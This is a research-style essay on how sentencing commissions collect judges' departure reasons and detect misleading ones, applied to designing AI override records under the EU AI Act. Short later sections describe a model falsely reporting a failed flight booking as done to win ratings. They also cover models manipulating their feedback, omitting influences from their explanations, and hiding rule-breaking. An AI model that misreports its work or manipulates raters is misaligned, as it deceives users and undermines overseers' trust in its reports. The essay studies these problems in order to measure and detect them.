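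The number of reasons per sentence appears to have doubled since the guidelines became advisory, but the older figures aren't strictly comparable. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reasons Given by Sentencing Courts for Sentences Below the Guideline Range* covers the months after *Booker*, from 12 January to 30 September 2005. It lists 8,718 reasons for 3,199 sentences that relied on *Booker* or the statute, or 2.7 per sentence. The most common entry, in 60% of the cases, was "18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)". The Commission counted that as one reason, whereas a judge who relies on the whole statute today could tick ten boxes. The 2005 total also includes 731 entries noting only that the judge had called the sentence a variance, and 418 for cases whose paperwork had too little information to identify a reason. Judges may well tick more boxes than they used to, but some of the increase comes from counting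 what was once one reason as several.

The 2005 list also had an entry for "general guideline adequacy issues", which judges raised 250 times, or in about 8% of those cases. The 2025 list has no equivalent entry and no separate one for policy disagreement. The Commission may count such disagreements under another heading or under "Other", which combines every reason cited fewer than 480 times with 1,014 cases in which the documents didn't fully explain the sentence. Readers therefore can't tell from the published table how often judges reject a guideline as a matter of policy, which is a serious omission in statistics meant to help improve the guidelines.

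### How Maryland rewrote its list

Maryland gives its judges a reference card with numbered reasons for departing, and they enter the numbers on the sentencing worksheet. The state commission replaced the list in July 2025, after comparing it with the reasons judges had actually submitted and surveying circuit court judges. It added reasons that came up often and dropped those that hardly ever did (Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

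One pair of new reasons covers offenders whose criminal history is more or less serious than their score indicates. The commission removed five reasons, including coercion or duress, the victim's participation in the offence, and "white collar" crime. It also rewrote the instructions to explain more clearly why it collects reasons. The new card has ten codes for sentences below the guidelines and nine for sentences above them.

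Basing the codes on what judges write is sensible, because judges who can't find a code that matches their thinking will tend to choose "other" or the nearest wrong answer. The new criminal history codes are particularly useful because, if judges keep using them to explain departures in one direction, the commission will know which part of the calculation to examine.

How often judges use a code is a poor test of whether it belongs on the list. Judges rarely sentence people who acted under duress, but when they do, the duress explains the departure almost completely. Those judges must now write out the reason under "other", and staff must read and sort what they write. A list based on past answers also tends to keep the reasons that the old list encouraged judges to give. The survey of judges should have reduced that problem, though it can't have removed it.

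None of the 19 codes lets a judge record disagreement with the guideline itself. Even the catch-all codes refer to "other circumstances of the crime and/or the offender". Four codes record who wanted the departure but not why. Two of these, one in each direction, are for sentences recommended by a prosecutor or the parole and probation agency, and the other two are for plea agreements.

Departure reasons are a small part of the Maryland worksheet, which has grown to more than 80 fields. A prosecutor or probation agent usually starts the form, and the judge or the judge's staff adds the sentence and any departure reason. In November 2025 the sentencing commission's staff began checking whether each field is still useful enough to keep.

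### Missing reasons

About one Virginia departure in six lacks a discernible reason. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's report gives two sets of totals for fiscal 2025. With one set, the share was 20% for sentences below the guidelines and 15% for those above. With the other, the shares were 20% and 18%, so the report gives little evidence that judges there explain leniency less carefully than severity.

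Judges in Virginia face no legal consequence for leaving out their reason for a departure, because nobody can appeal on that ground. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2022), a 2022 bill, Senate Bill 137, would have required an explanation that adequately accounted for the sentence, and a judge's failure to give one could have led to resentencing. The bill did not pass, so the commission could only encourage judges to be as detailed as possible.

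Reasons are also hard to use without the facts of the case. In July 2021 Virginia added a one-page sheet for details of the offence and the offender. Many courts left it incomplete or didn't send it. The first year's returns omitted the type of drug in 49% of drug cases, the value of the stolen goods in 68% of larceny cases, and the victim's injury in 37% of assault cases. The commission warned that it could not write new robbery guidelines without this information.

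The federal courts had a milder version of the problem, and it seems to have improved. GAO's *Federal Drug Offenses* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, examined drug sentences from fiscal 1999 to 2001. The Commission had received at least 96% of the key documents, but some were incomplete or too hard to interpret. These were concentrated in certain districts, so a national total can look almost complete even when one district's data is unusable.

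The courts and the Commission then revised the form, and its use became compulsory. They also trained judges and staff, and moved submission online. By fiscal 2007, courts were using the new form in almost 90% of cases, and the Commission told GAO that unclear paperwork had become much less common. The Commission's own tables are consistent with this. Documents had too little detail to explain the sentence in 13% of the 2005 cases, and too little to explain it fully in 6% of the downward variances in 2025. Because several things changed together, the improvement can't be attributed to the form alone.

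### The survey that England and Wales gave up

England and Wales tried a more ambitious record. From October 2010 to March 2015, Crown Court judges filled in a paper form whenever they passed sentence. They ticked the factors they had taken into account and wrote down the sentence, according to the *Crown Court Sentencing Survey* page of the Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for both countries.

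The survey covered every sentence, including ordinary ones, which is an advantage over a form that collects detailed reasons mainly for departures. Family ties appear in a quarter of the federal downward variances, but that figure alone doesn't show that family ties lead to lower sentences, because they may be just as common among defendants sentenced within the range. To find out, the Commission would need the same information about both groups, the kind of information the English survey was designed to collect.

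The Sentencing Council's *Annex B* (2015) reports that courts returned 61% of their forms in 2011, 58% in the last nine months of 2012, 60% in 2013 and 64% in 2014. The 2014 rate varied from 15% at one court to 94% at another, and 18 of the 74 courts returned fewer than half their forms.

The Council compared the returned forms with the Ministry of Justice's records of all Crown Court sentences. The proportions of each offence and sentence type differed by less than two percentage points. Prison terms averaged 2 years 6 months in the survey and 2 years 4 months in the Ministry's records, and terms for arson and criminal damage were 18% longer in the survey. The Council judged the sample generally representative, but it could check only what the Ministry also recorded, which didn't include judges' reasons. Judges who skipped the form may have reasoned differently from those who completed it,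 and weighting the sample by offence or sentence would not reveal that.

Using paper forms also caused problems. Each new guideline needed a new form, and some courts kept using the old ones. The sexual offences guideline was so complicated that the questions no longer fitted on one page.

In February 2015 the Sentencing Council announced that it would stop the Crown Court Sentencing Survey. *Important news about the Crown Court Sentencing Survey* (2015) cites the "not inconsiderable administrative burden" on judges and court managers, and the Council's wish to study magistrates' courts as well. It also credits the survey's assault forms with helping to show that certain factors had pushed up sentences, and its robbery forms with giving the Council evidence for treating street, commercial and home robberies separately.

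The Sentencing Council now runs shorter collections on particular offences in both kinds of court, according to its *Data collections*. These are cheaper and probably answer the Council's existing questions better, but they are less likely to reveal a problem nobody was looking for.

Maryland's commission, by comparison, received worksheets for 93.5% of eligible cases in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them electronically. The Maryland worksheet is useful in court because it calculates the guideline range, whereas the English form was extra work for someone else's research. That probably explains part of the difference. Virginia's half-empty details sheet shows that putting a question on an official form doesn't guarantee an answer.

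### Who gets to read the reasons

The federal form is labeled "Not for Public Disclosure". It contains the defendant's Social Security number and home address, and it may show that the defendant informed on someone else, which could expose the defendant to retaliation. In Virginia, by contrast, the signed worksheets become part of the official case record. Maryland's worksheets can be hard to obtain. Two people who had represented themselves in court described this difficulty at the commission's public hearing in December 2025.

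One argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. A judge may be more willing to write that a guideline is unjust, or that a prosecutor's case was weak, if the comment won't appear in a newspaper. Someone who overrides an AI system at work has a similar worry if a manager can use the record in a performance review or a lawyer can produce it after an accident.

Secrecy also has disadvantages. A defendant can't challenge a false reason without seeing it, and outside researchers can't test the commission's conclusions. The judge may also give a full explanation in court and a cursory one on the form, and few people can compare the two. None of these systems has tested whether judges write more honestly when fewer people will read their reasons.

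Virginia's failed bill would probably have led judges to write longer explanations to avoid resentencings, but longer explanations are not necessarily more honest. Federal judges already face appeals over their sentences, and almost half the reasons they give for downward variances repeat the statute. They may do this partly to protect themselves, although a form that invites judges to tick every relevant box would have much the same effect.

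The Sentencing Council reached a reasonable compromise with its survey by publishing anonymised records of individual sentences, so that outsiders could do their own analysis. An organisation that uses AI could do the same with its reason codes while restricting access to names and free text. It should also decide in advance whether managers may use override records to assess staff, and tell staff its decision.

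### The fields an AI override record needs

A person who overrides an AI system has less time than a judge and may override it many times a day, so the record has to be much shorter than the federal form. Software can fill in most of it.

| Field | Who fills it in | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, instructions in force, date and time | Software | Finding the system responsible after later updates |
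| The recommendation and everything shown with it | Software | Showing what the person was reacting to |
| Final decision, and how it differs | Software | Measuring the size and direction of overrides |
| Who decided, and who else asked for the change | Software where possible | Separating a person's own judgment from an instruction |
| Facts corrected | Person | Separating bad input from bad advice |
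| One main reason | Person | Sorting objections by the remedy they need |
| Rule or instruction at fault, if known | Person | Directing the complaint to the right text |
| A sentence of explanation | Person | Catching problems that the codes miss |

The list of main reasons can be short: the facts were wrong, the case was unusual, the rule is wrong, or the system didn't follow the rule. The judge's form has no real counterpart to the last reason, because a judge departs from the rule itself, not from a system's application of it. That reason is essential for AI because a model that ignores a good rule needs retraining, while one that follows a bad rule needs a new rule. People should also be able to answer "I don't know", since a programmer may see that suggested code is broken without knowing why the model wrote it.

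*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum run by the European Commission, explains the second row of the table with a hospital example. A clinician overrides a confident recommendation, and the question is whether the organisation could show six months later what the clinician saw, what confidence score appeared and which version of the model produced it. If the AI company has replaced the model by then, nobody can recover this information by running the case again.

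The person's authority also matters. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns companies against relying on an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, what should prompt them to intervene and where they can take a problem. Most of this could be recorded once for each role rather than for every override.

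The English survey suggests that the organisation should also collect the same information for a random sample of recommendations that people accepted. Otherwise it won't know whether the circumstances people cite when they disagree are just as common when they agree. A sample of a few per cent would avoid most of the burden that ended the survey.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that deals directly with human overrides, and its rules for high-risk systems come close to requiring such a record. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it safely. The article does not require them to record why they intervened.

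A separate provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and trace how it worked. The law lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result, but they don't have to include the verifier's reasons.

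*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share a decision, because failures often come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes between parties, when someone checks the system's work, how they repair a mistake and who is responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over advice from an airline's chatbot. This is a proposed reading of the law, and regulators may accept simpler records. The scheme would show that someone intervened, but an organisation would still need a reason code to learn whether that person objected to the facts, the rule or the model.

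None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is meant for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change.

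Organisations that use high-risk systems must also keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That may be long enough to investigate a single incident, but it is too short for a revision process as slow as the federal one, which takes about 17 months. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months would lose its records of the early overrides before it could compare them with overrides made under the new rule.

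## Detecting reasons that hide the real ground

A well-designed form can still collect misleading answers. A judge who thinks the range is too high for the bank robber with the toy gun could depart and write that the guideline is too harsh. She could also impose the same sentence without departing, by finding the evidence about the toy too weak. Or the prosecutor could agree to leave the toy out of the case, and the judge might never hear of it. The Commission would learn of an objection only if the judge departed.

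Some misleading records involve no deceit. One judge may choose a reason because it will survive an appeal. Another may tick the first box that fits because the next hearing is about to start, and a third may use a phrase that only people in the courthouse understand. Stricter review might discourage the first judge, but it would not give the second more time or explain the third's phrase to outsiders.

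### Findings that make a departure unnecessary

Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller argue in *Policing Politics at Sentencing* (2009) that when the federal guidelines were binding, a judge ran less risk of reversal by adjusting the offence level than by departing from the range. Appeal courts deferred widely to the judge's factual findings. But a departure also required the legal conclusion that the case fell outside the typical ones the Commission had in mind, and appeal courts reviewed that conclusion more strictly.

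Judges also risked reversal if they wrote down some of their sincere reasons. *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines* (Schanzenbach and Tiller, 2005) reports that appeal courts had reversed departures based on family responsibilities, rehabilitation after arrest and exemplary military service. A judge moved by any of these could instead look for one of the many facts that lower a sentence under the guidelines. For example, a "minor" participant in a crime gets two offense levels off and a "minimal" participant gets four, with no clear line between them.

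Schanzenbach and Tiller tested whether judges used facts this way in 365,062 federal cases from 1992 to 2001. They expected judges appointed by Democratic presidents to prefer shorter sentences for violent, theft and drug crimes than Republican appointees would. The Commission does not release judges' names, so they examined how sentences changed with the share of Democratic appointees on each district's bench. The table shows how much longer or shorter sentences would be if Democratic presidents, rather than Republican ones, had appointed the whole bench.

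| Defendants compared at the same | Violent crime | Theft | Drug crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final offence level, after the judge's findings | 6.4 months shorter | 3.6 months shorter | 1.7 months longer |
| Starting offence level, before most findings | 8.9 months shorter | 7.6 months shorter | 7.1 months shorter |

None of the differences in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level, but in the second row, those for violent and drug crime are. The gaps in that row are roughly a tenth of the average sentence for these crimes, which was 70 months.

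The two rows differ because the final offence level already contains the judge's findings. If one judge finds the toy gun proved and gives the robber 78 months, and another finds it unproved and gives 57, both sentences are at the bottom of their ranges. An analyst who compares each sentence with its own range will conclude that the two judges are equally severe, although their sentences differ by 21 months. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) makes the same criticism of research on race. Many studies control for the sentence the guidelines recommend, which hides any disparity that arose earlier, in charging, bargaining or fact-finding.

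The pattern also appears in cases without a departure. In 147,589 such cases involving violence, theft or drugs, the estimated gap between the two kinds of bench was 7.8 months. Some of this gap may come from judges choosing different points within the range, but none of it would appear in a study of departures.

The political make-up of the appeal court provides a further check. If fear of reversal limited departures, Democratic appointees should make larger downward departures where Democratic appointees also dominated the appeal court. Excluding departures for helping prosecutors, their downward departures were about 6.6 months larger in those courts. The offence levels they calculated hardly varied with the politics of the appeal court, as expected if appeal judges rarely disturb findings of fact. The researchers found a reliable difference in the size of departures but not in how often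 judges made them.

These estimates describe benches and don't identify any false finding. They also can't show whether one party's appointees are too lenient or the other's too harsh. The researchers' later study, *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines* (2008), used a smaller dataset that did identify the party of the president who appointed each judge. Bibas and colleagues report that both studies found a gap of seven to eight months for serious crimes. Even so, two honest judges can read ambiguous evidence differently because they have different ideas about crime. The research shows that judges' preferences affect their findings, but not that the judges know it.

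Departure records are especially poor at showing when judges wanted a harsher sentence. Most guideline adjustments raise the offence level, so a judge who wanted a longer sentence could usually impose one without departing. Upward departures made up only 0.6–0.8% of sentences in fiscal years 1998 to 2002. A commission that looked only at departures would conclude that judges almost never found its guidelines too lenient.

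Bibas and colleagues want appeal courts to look harder at findings that change a sentence substantially, and at the combined effect of several findings in one case. They are much less comfortable with departures based on disagreement with the Commission's policy, which the Supreme Court allowed for crack cocaine in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007). They argue that such departures invite inconsistency because appeal courts have no objective benchmark for judging them. That is a fair worry about sentencing, but a ban on stating disagreement would make it harder for a commission to learn from its records, because judges who still disagree would have a reason to express it through the facts they find.

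A change in the rules of review can expose stated reasons that hide the real ones. *Racial Disparities, Judge Characteristics, and Standards of Review in Sentencing* (Schanzenbach, 2015) found that Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees when the guidelines were less binding. If judges' sentences diverge when review loosens, their earlier agreement partly reflected what an appeal court would accept.

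### Bargains before the hearing

Lawyers can shape the record before a judge sees the case. When the federal guidelines took effect, about 85% of federal convictions came from guilty pleas. Schulhofer and Nagel (1989), in *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, interviewed people in four districts about the first fifteen months. Most cases followed the guidelines, but in an identifiable minority the lawyers got around them in one of four ways:

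- In charge bargaining, the prosecutor drops or reduces a charge.
- In fact bargaining, the two sides agree on a version of events, such as a robbery without a toy gun.
- In guideline-factor bargaining, they agree on how an adjustment applies, for example that the robber did not direct the driver.
- In date bargaining, they settle on an offence date that keeps the case outside the new guidelines.

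The researchers did not choose the four districts at random, and Nagel was a member of the Sentencing Commission, so we can't estimate a national rate from the study. But it shows how a sentence that evades the guidelines can appear in the statistics as one that follows them. Judges can reject facts that the lawyers agree on, but only if they have another source of information.

Schulhofer and Nagel review state evidence suggesting that when guidelines restrict one kind of bargaining, lawyers turn to another. In Minnesota, lawyers bargained directly over the sentence in 60% of cases in 1978 and 26% in 1982, after the state had introduced guidelines. Bargains over charges, which the guidelines did not control, rose from 21% to 31%. That rise was much smaller than the fall in sentence bargaining, so lawyers didn't replace every sentence bargain with a charge bargain. But in the state's second-largest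 county, sentence bargaining almost disappeared and charge bargaining tripled.

After Pennsylvania introduced sentencing guidelines, prosecutors dropped more counts and reduced more charges to less serious offences. The reductions in seriousness were larger in cities, where the guidelines tended to be harsher than past practice. This suggests that prosecutors were trying to avoid harsh recommendations, since a general change in how they worked would not obviously have affected cities more.

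Estimates of how often parties evade the federal sentencing guidelines depend on how evasion is defined. Criminal Legal News' *Fictional Pleas and Hidden Departures* cites a pre-*Booker* study in which the parties circumvented the guidelines in 20–30% of cases. It also cites 2019 research by the law professor Thea Johnson, who found that "fictional pleas" and "hidden departures" were common in federal courts. In a fictional plea, the defendant admits to an offence that doesn't match what happened. Criminal Legal News criticises the Sentencing Commission for concentrating on sentences outside the guideline range, because a bargain that changes the range could also be a sign that the guideline is wrong.

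Records may lose the most information about the guidelines that people dislike most. If prosecutors and defence lawyers in a district both think the toy gun provision is absurd, they can routinely leave toy guns out of the facts they give the judge. The few remaining toy gun cases will come from lawyers who don't mind the provision, and the sentences may fall within the guideline range. Widespread objection to the provision would then partly explain a high rate of agreement with it. To detect this, a commission needs both the facts the judge relied on and the police report or original charge.

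### Drug amounts that follow the law

A federal crack cocaine case carries a minimum sentence of ten years if it involves more than a set amount. In 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised that amount from 50 grams to 280 grams. Researchers could then test whether people were choosing the recorded amounts for their legal effect. If they were, cases should cluster at the new threshold.

Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, examined the amounts recorded in 50,273 crack cases sentenced under the guidelines of 1999 to 2015. Before the change, about 0.5% of cases involved 280–290 grams. Afterwards the share was 3.3 percentage points higher overall, with a rise of 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants. The data included only 544 white defendants from after the change, so Tuttle checked whether chance could explain the racial gap.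 A gap as large as the real one appeared in six of 500 simulations that gave white defendants the same underlying rates as the others.

The roundness of 280 grams does not explain a new cluster there after 2010. The amount is about ten ounces, which a dealer might well carry (the statistics blog StatsChat, 2020), but ten ounces was just as round a number before 2010. Records of the drugs that police and federal agents seized also show no new cluster.

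The drug amount used in sentencing can differ from the amount seized, because a prosecutor can rely on an informant's account of earlier sales and can attribute the total sold by a conspiracy to each member. Tuttle looked for where the cluster first appeared. Neither surveys of drug use and selling nor state cases in Florida explained it, but it did appear in federal prosecutors' own case files.

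About 30% of prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010 had an unusually high share at 280–290 grams. One such case was usually enough to put a prosecutor in this group, so the figure is fragile. Tuttle therefore also used statistical methods that allow for chance, which gave estimates of 22% to 30%. Prosecutors whose cases had clustered at the old 50-gram threshold were later more likely to have cases at 280 grams. Those who moved to another district tended to continue the practice, so local courts alone don't explain it.

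One of the two main innocent explanations, from the economist David Bjerk, is that defendants bargain larger amounts down to the threshold. The direction matters because, as Cooper explains in a draft paper on the same subject, pushing an amount down to the threshold probably has little effect on the sentence, while pushing one up to it can lengthen the sentence dramatically. If Bjerk's account explained the new cluster, the share of cases above 290 grams should have fallen, but it rose slightly. The share between 50 and 280 grams fell by enough to account for about 80% of the new cluster, with a margin of error from roughly half to all of it. The cluster was also larger among cases that went to trial, where there was no plea bargain, though such cases are not typical.

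The other explanation is that prosecutors prove only as much as they need. A dealer who sold a kilogram might have been recorded as selling 50 grams under the old law and 280 under the new one, without anyone exaggerating. If so, the new cluster at 280 grams should have come mainly from the old one at 50. But the share of cases at 50–60 grams fell by only half a percentage point, far too little to account for the new cluster.

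A 2015 working paper by Rhodes and colleagues for the Bureau of Justice Statistics found no sign that prosecutors used drug weights differently by race. Tuttle replies that the paper did not separate clusters caused by legal thresholds from those that always form at round numbers. Because the threshold moved, the two can be separated. Tuttle also found that amounts between 60 and 280 grams followed nearly the same pattern for each racial group before 2010, so a difference in actual drug dealing is a less likely cause of the later gap.

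A change in the standard of proof offers another test. In June 2013 the Supreme Court held in *Alleyne v. United States* that prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises a minimum sentence. Until then, a judge only had to find the drug amount more likely than not. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases with a recorded amount that were at 280–290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. This suggests that some of the earlier amounts would not have convinced a jury.

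The evidence from *Alleyne* is less secure than that from the moving threshold. Tuttle estimates a sudden drop of 13 to 17 points at the date of the ruling, depending on how many days before and after it are included. Only the estimate from the widest window is significant at the 5% level. Two months after the ruling, the Attorney General also told prosecutors to stop charging some non-violent defendants with amounts that trigger minimum sentences. But about two-thirds of the defendants in the cluster had too much criminal history to qualify, and Tuttle found no rebound when a later Attorney General withdrew the instruction in 2017.

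This evidence shows that many of the recorded amounts depended on the law as well as on the drugs, though it can't show that a particular defendant's 280 grams was an exaggeration. Anyone who used these amounts to set the next threshold would be relying on data that partly reflect responses to the current one.

### Codes that are true but explain nothing

Virginia judges give "plea agreement" as their reason for departing from the sentencing guidelines more often than any other, whether they sentence above or below them. The reason is usually true, but it gives the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission almost no help in working out what was wrong with its recommendation.

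Some simple arithmetic shows how to find such codes. Bayes' rule for updating odds gives

odds of a downward departure, given the code = overall odds × (share of downward departures with the code ÷ share of upward departures with the code).

By one of its counts, Virginia had 1,714 downward and 1,612 upward departures in fiscal 2025, so the overall odds were about 1.06 to 1. Suppose judges cited a plea agreement in 30% of each group. The fraction in brackets would be 1, and learning that a case had this code would leave the odds exactly where they were. If judges cited a victim's request in 6% of downward departures and 1% of upward ones, the odds would rise to more than 6 to 1. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

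A code can indicate the direction of a departure but explain little about it. Virginia's common reasons for lower sentences include "judicial discretion", which restates the judge's power to depart, and unspecified mitigating facts of the case. Its common reasons for higher sentences are mostly more specific, such as the degree of the victim's injury, the type of victim and the number of offences. A commission could investigate whether its guidelines give those factors enough weight, but it could do little with "judicial discretion".

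When the recorded reason for a departure is a plea agreement, the commission should also ask why the two sides agreed to that sentence. The prosecutor may have had a weak witness, or both sides may have thought the guideline's recommendation was unfair. Only the second reason is evidence against the guideline. The judge may not know which it was, so the commission would do better to ask the lawyers.

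### Separating gaming from haste and shorthand

A misleading entry can have any of several causes, and one pattern in the data is rarely enough to tell which, so the tests work best in combination.

| Pattern | What it may indicate | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Values gather just past a legal threshold | Someone chose the value for its consequences | Whether the cluster moves when the threshold does, and whether earlier records contain it |
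| Findings or reasons change when review does | Earlier entries partly reflected what would survive review | Whether the mix of cases or another policy changed at the same time |
| One code covers very different cases | Haste or shorthand | Whether the cases share something the data omit |
| The code and the transcript disagree | Gaming or careless form-filling | Whether the disagreements favour reasons that are safer on appeal |

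A commission could compare the federal form with what the judge said in court for a random sample of a few hundred departures. Two readers who have not seen the forms would identify the main reason in each transcript. If they agree with each other but not with the form, the form is probably wrong. Frequent disagreement between the readers would mean that the judge's explanation was unclear or that the codes overlap.

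The type of mismatch between the form and the transcript would help to identify the cause. If the form is honest shorthand, the transcript adds detail that fits the code. For example, the form mentions a plea agreement, and the prosecutor explains in court that a witness has left the country. Haste should produce scattered errors that become more common on busy days, while gaming should produce errors mostly in one direction. If judges talk in court mainly about a defendant's children but tick a box that appeal courts are known to accept, the commission has good reason to suspect gaming.

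Transcripts have limits too. Judges know that an appeal court may read them, so their spoken reasons may be as guarded as their written ones. And if the lawyers agreed beforehand to leave out the toy gun, it will be missing from the transcript as well as the form.

### When people steer the software

Someone who disagrees with an AI system can also avoid recording an override. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing any loan with a score below 600. A loan officer who trusts an applicant with a score of 590 can override the refusal and explain why, or can enter a more generous estimate of the applicant's income and raise the score to 602. The second method is quicker and attracts less attention, but the bank's records will show that the officer agreed with the software.

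Tuttle's approach would work well here. The bank should keep every version of the inputs and look for scores that cluster just above the 600 cut-off. It could then raise the cut-off to 620 in some branches. If the cluster moves to just above 620 there and stays just above 600 elsewhere, staff are adjusting the inputs to get the result they want. Payslips would show whether they are inventing income or correcting an estimate that was too low. If they are correcting estimates, the bank will have learned something useful about the software, so it should check the payslips before it disciplines anyone.

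Empty codes are also common in AI feedback. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was false, rude, too long or simply unwelcome. The Bayes calculation for Virginia's codes applies to any label a developer collects. If people use a label equally often for answers that were too cautious and answers that were not cautious enough, the developer can't use it to decide whether to make the system more or less cautious.

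### When the model influences its own feedback

Unlike the sentencing guideline a judge consults, a language model can talk a user into agreeing with it, and the user's rating may then become training data. Williams and colleagues have studied models that learn to manipulate the users whose feedback trains them.

A model can learn to give false reports without setting out to deceive anyone. Suppose a travel assistant fails to book a flight. It can admit the failure, which annoys the user, or report that the booking went through, which gets a thumbs-up. If people chose the false message over the true one 88% of the time, a reward model of the kind used in preference training would score the false message about two points higher. Further training would make false messages more common, so ratings would rise even though the service was getting worse.

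The user in this example is sincere, so a more detailed feedback form would not help. The developer needs information that the model can't influence, such as the airline's booking record or a second rating from the user after the travel date. The developer should also compare different groups of users, because a model that misleads only the few people who are easiest to persuade may still have a good average rating and good average accuracy.

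### Checking a model's stated reasons

When a developer asks a model why it gave an answer, the explanation is more text from the same model, and training may have rewarded explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they are accurate. A judge's written reasons have a similar weakness, but researchers can run the same case through a model again with one fact changed, which no one can do with a judge.

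One such test plants a clue. The researcher asks a set of questions, then asks them again with a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. Where the remark changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation ought to mention it. The result is a simple proportion:

disclosure rate = explanations that mention the clue ÷ answers that the clue changed.

If the remark changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 80 of those explanations, the disclosure rate is 40%. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the researcher also has to repeat the questions without the remark and allow for this variation. Otherwise the test would penalise the model for not mentioning a remark that had no effect.

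A low rate of mentioning the planted remark shows that the model's explanations are incomplete, but not that the model is hiding anything. The model may have no reliable access to what caused its answer, or it may have learned to keep explanations short. A high rate is only limited evidence that the explanations are complete, since a model could mention an obvious planted remark and still leave out subtler influences that nobody tested.

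### Asking a model to report its own violations

OpenAI has worked on training models to report their own rule-breaking, in what it calls confessions. As with the box on the federal form for disagreement with a guideline, the decision-maker is asked to disclose a departure that others might miss. Both depend on how honest answers are treated. If a confession lowers the reward a model receives for its original answer, training will favour models that break rules and hide it. The developer therefore has to reward the accuracy of the confession separately.

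To measure whether confessions work, a developer needs cases in which it already knows whether the model broke a rule. It then has to count both missed violations and false confessions, because one rate can be low while the other is a serious problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers break a rule, and the model confesses to 90 of them. If it also confesses wrongly in 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 495 false confessions, and only about 15% of its 585 confessions are true. Those confessions might still be useful for choosing answers for a person to check, but they would be a poor basis for automatic retraining.

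A model may also misread a clause in the specification, break it, and sincerely report compliance. The developer will find such cases only by having someone other than the model compare the answer with the clause.

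## Separating flaws in the guidance from bias in the departures

Suppose judges depart downwards in 60 of 100 robberies with a toy gun, and all of them give honest reasons. That 60% rate could result from judges correcting a guideline that adds too many levels for toy guns, or from judges being too lenient towards some defendants when the guideline is sound.

Breaking the figure down by group can reveal bias in the departures, but it doesn't show whether the rule is right. Suppose 50 of the robbers are white and 50 are Black, their cases are otherwise alike, and judges depart for 45 of the white robbers and 15 of the Black ones. The judges are treating the two groups differently. If the rule is too harsh, 35 Black robbers and 5 white ones are serving sentences that are too long, and the commission should lower the levels for everyone. Banning departures instead would make treatment equal,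 but all 100 robbers would then get sentences that are too long. If the rule is right, 60 robbers got a reduction they didn't deserve, and the commission should discourage departures.

Comparing judges also helps. Most federal courts assign cases by some kind of random draw, so judges in the same courthouse should see a similar mix of defendants over time. If nearly all of them depart from one provision, the provision is more likely to be at fault, but the commission should look at the judges themselves if a few of them account for most of the departures. Agreement among judges doesn't prove that a rule is bad, though, because they may share a prejudice.

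Comparisons between courthouses are weaker because the cases differ. GAO found that departure rates in federal drug cases varied between districts and circuits even after adjusting for offence and offender characteristics. It did not conclude that the variation was unwarranted, because it lacked the data to compare the cases fully.

### How much of the gap comes from departures

Mustard (2001), in *Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in Sentencing*, analysed the sentences federal judges gave 77,236 people between October 1991 and September 1994, when the guidelines were binding. White defendants received 32 months on average and Black defendants received 64. After controlling for the district, the type of offence and the exact box of the sentencing grid, Mustard found that Black defendants received sentences 5.5 months longer than white defendants did.

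Mustard repeated the calculation using only the 56,199 sentences within the guidelines, and attributed the difference between the two results to departures.

| Gap after controls | All cases | Cases within the guidelines | Share attributed to departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants compared with white | 5.5 months longer | 2.4 months longer | 56% |
| Hispanic defendants compared with white | 4.5 months longer | 0.7 months shorter (not significant) | All |
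| Women compared with men | 5.5 months shorter | 1.8 months shorter | 67% |

With further controls for income, education, age, citizenship and dependents, Black defendants' odds of a downward departure were about a third lower than those of white defendants. When Black defendants did receive one, it reduced their sentences by 4.3 fewer months. The racial gap in sentence length was particularly large for drug trafficking, at 10.5 months overall and 3.6 months among sentences within the guidelines.

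The 56% figure doesn't mean that judges are more biased when they depart. A range of 57 to 71 months allows a difference of at most 14 months, but a departure can change a sentence by much more, so a judge with the same prejudice in every case would create larger disparities outside the range. The subtraction also treats the cases within the guidelines as a fair sample, although they are what remains after someone picked out the departures.

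Prosecutors often requested the departures Mustard studied, which include reductions for helping the authorities. In the drug cases that GAO studied from fiscal 1999 to 2001, 28% of sentences were below the range because a prosecutor had asked for such a reduction, and 16% were below it for other reasons. Mustard mentions anecdotal evidence that investigators are more likely to approach white defendants for help, and that Black and Hispanic defendants may trust investigators less. If so, a judge who granted every prosecutor's request would produce a racial gap without adding any bias.

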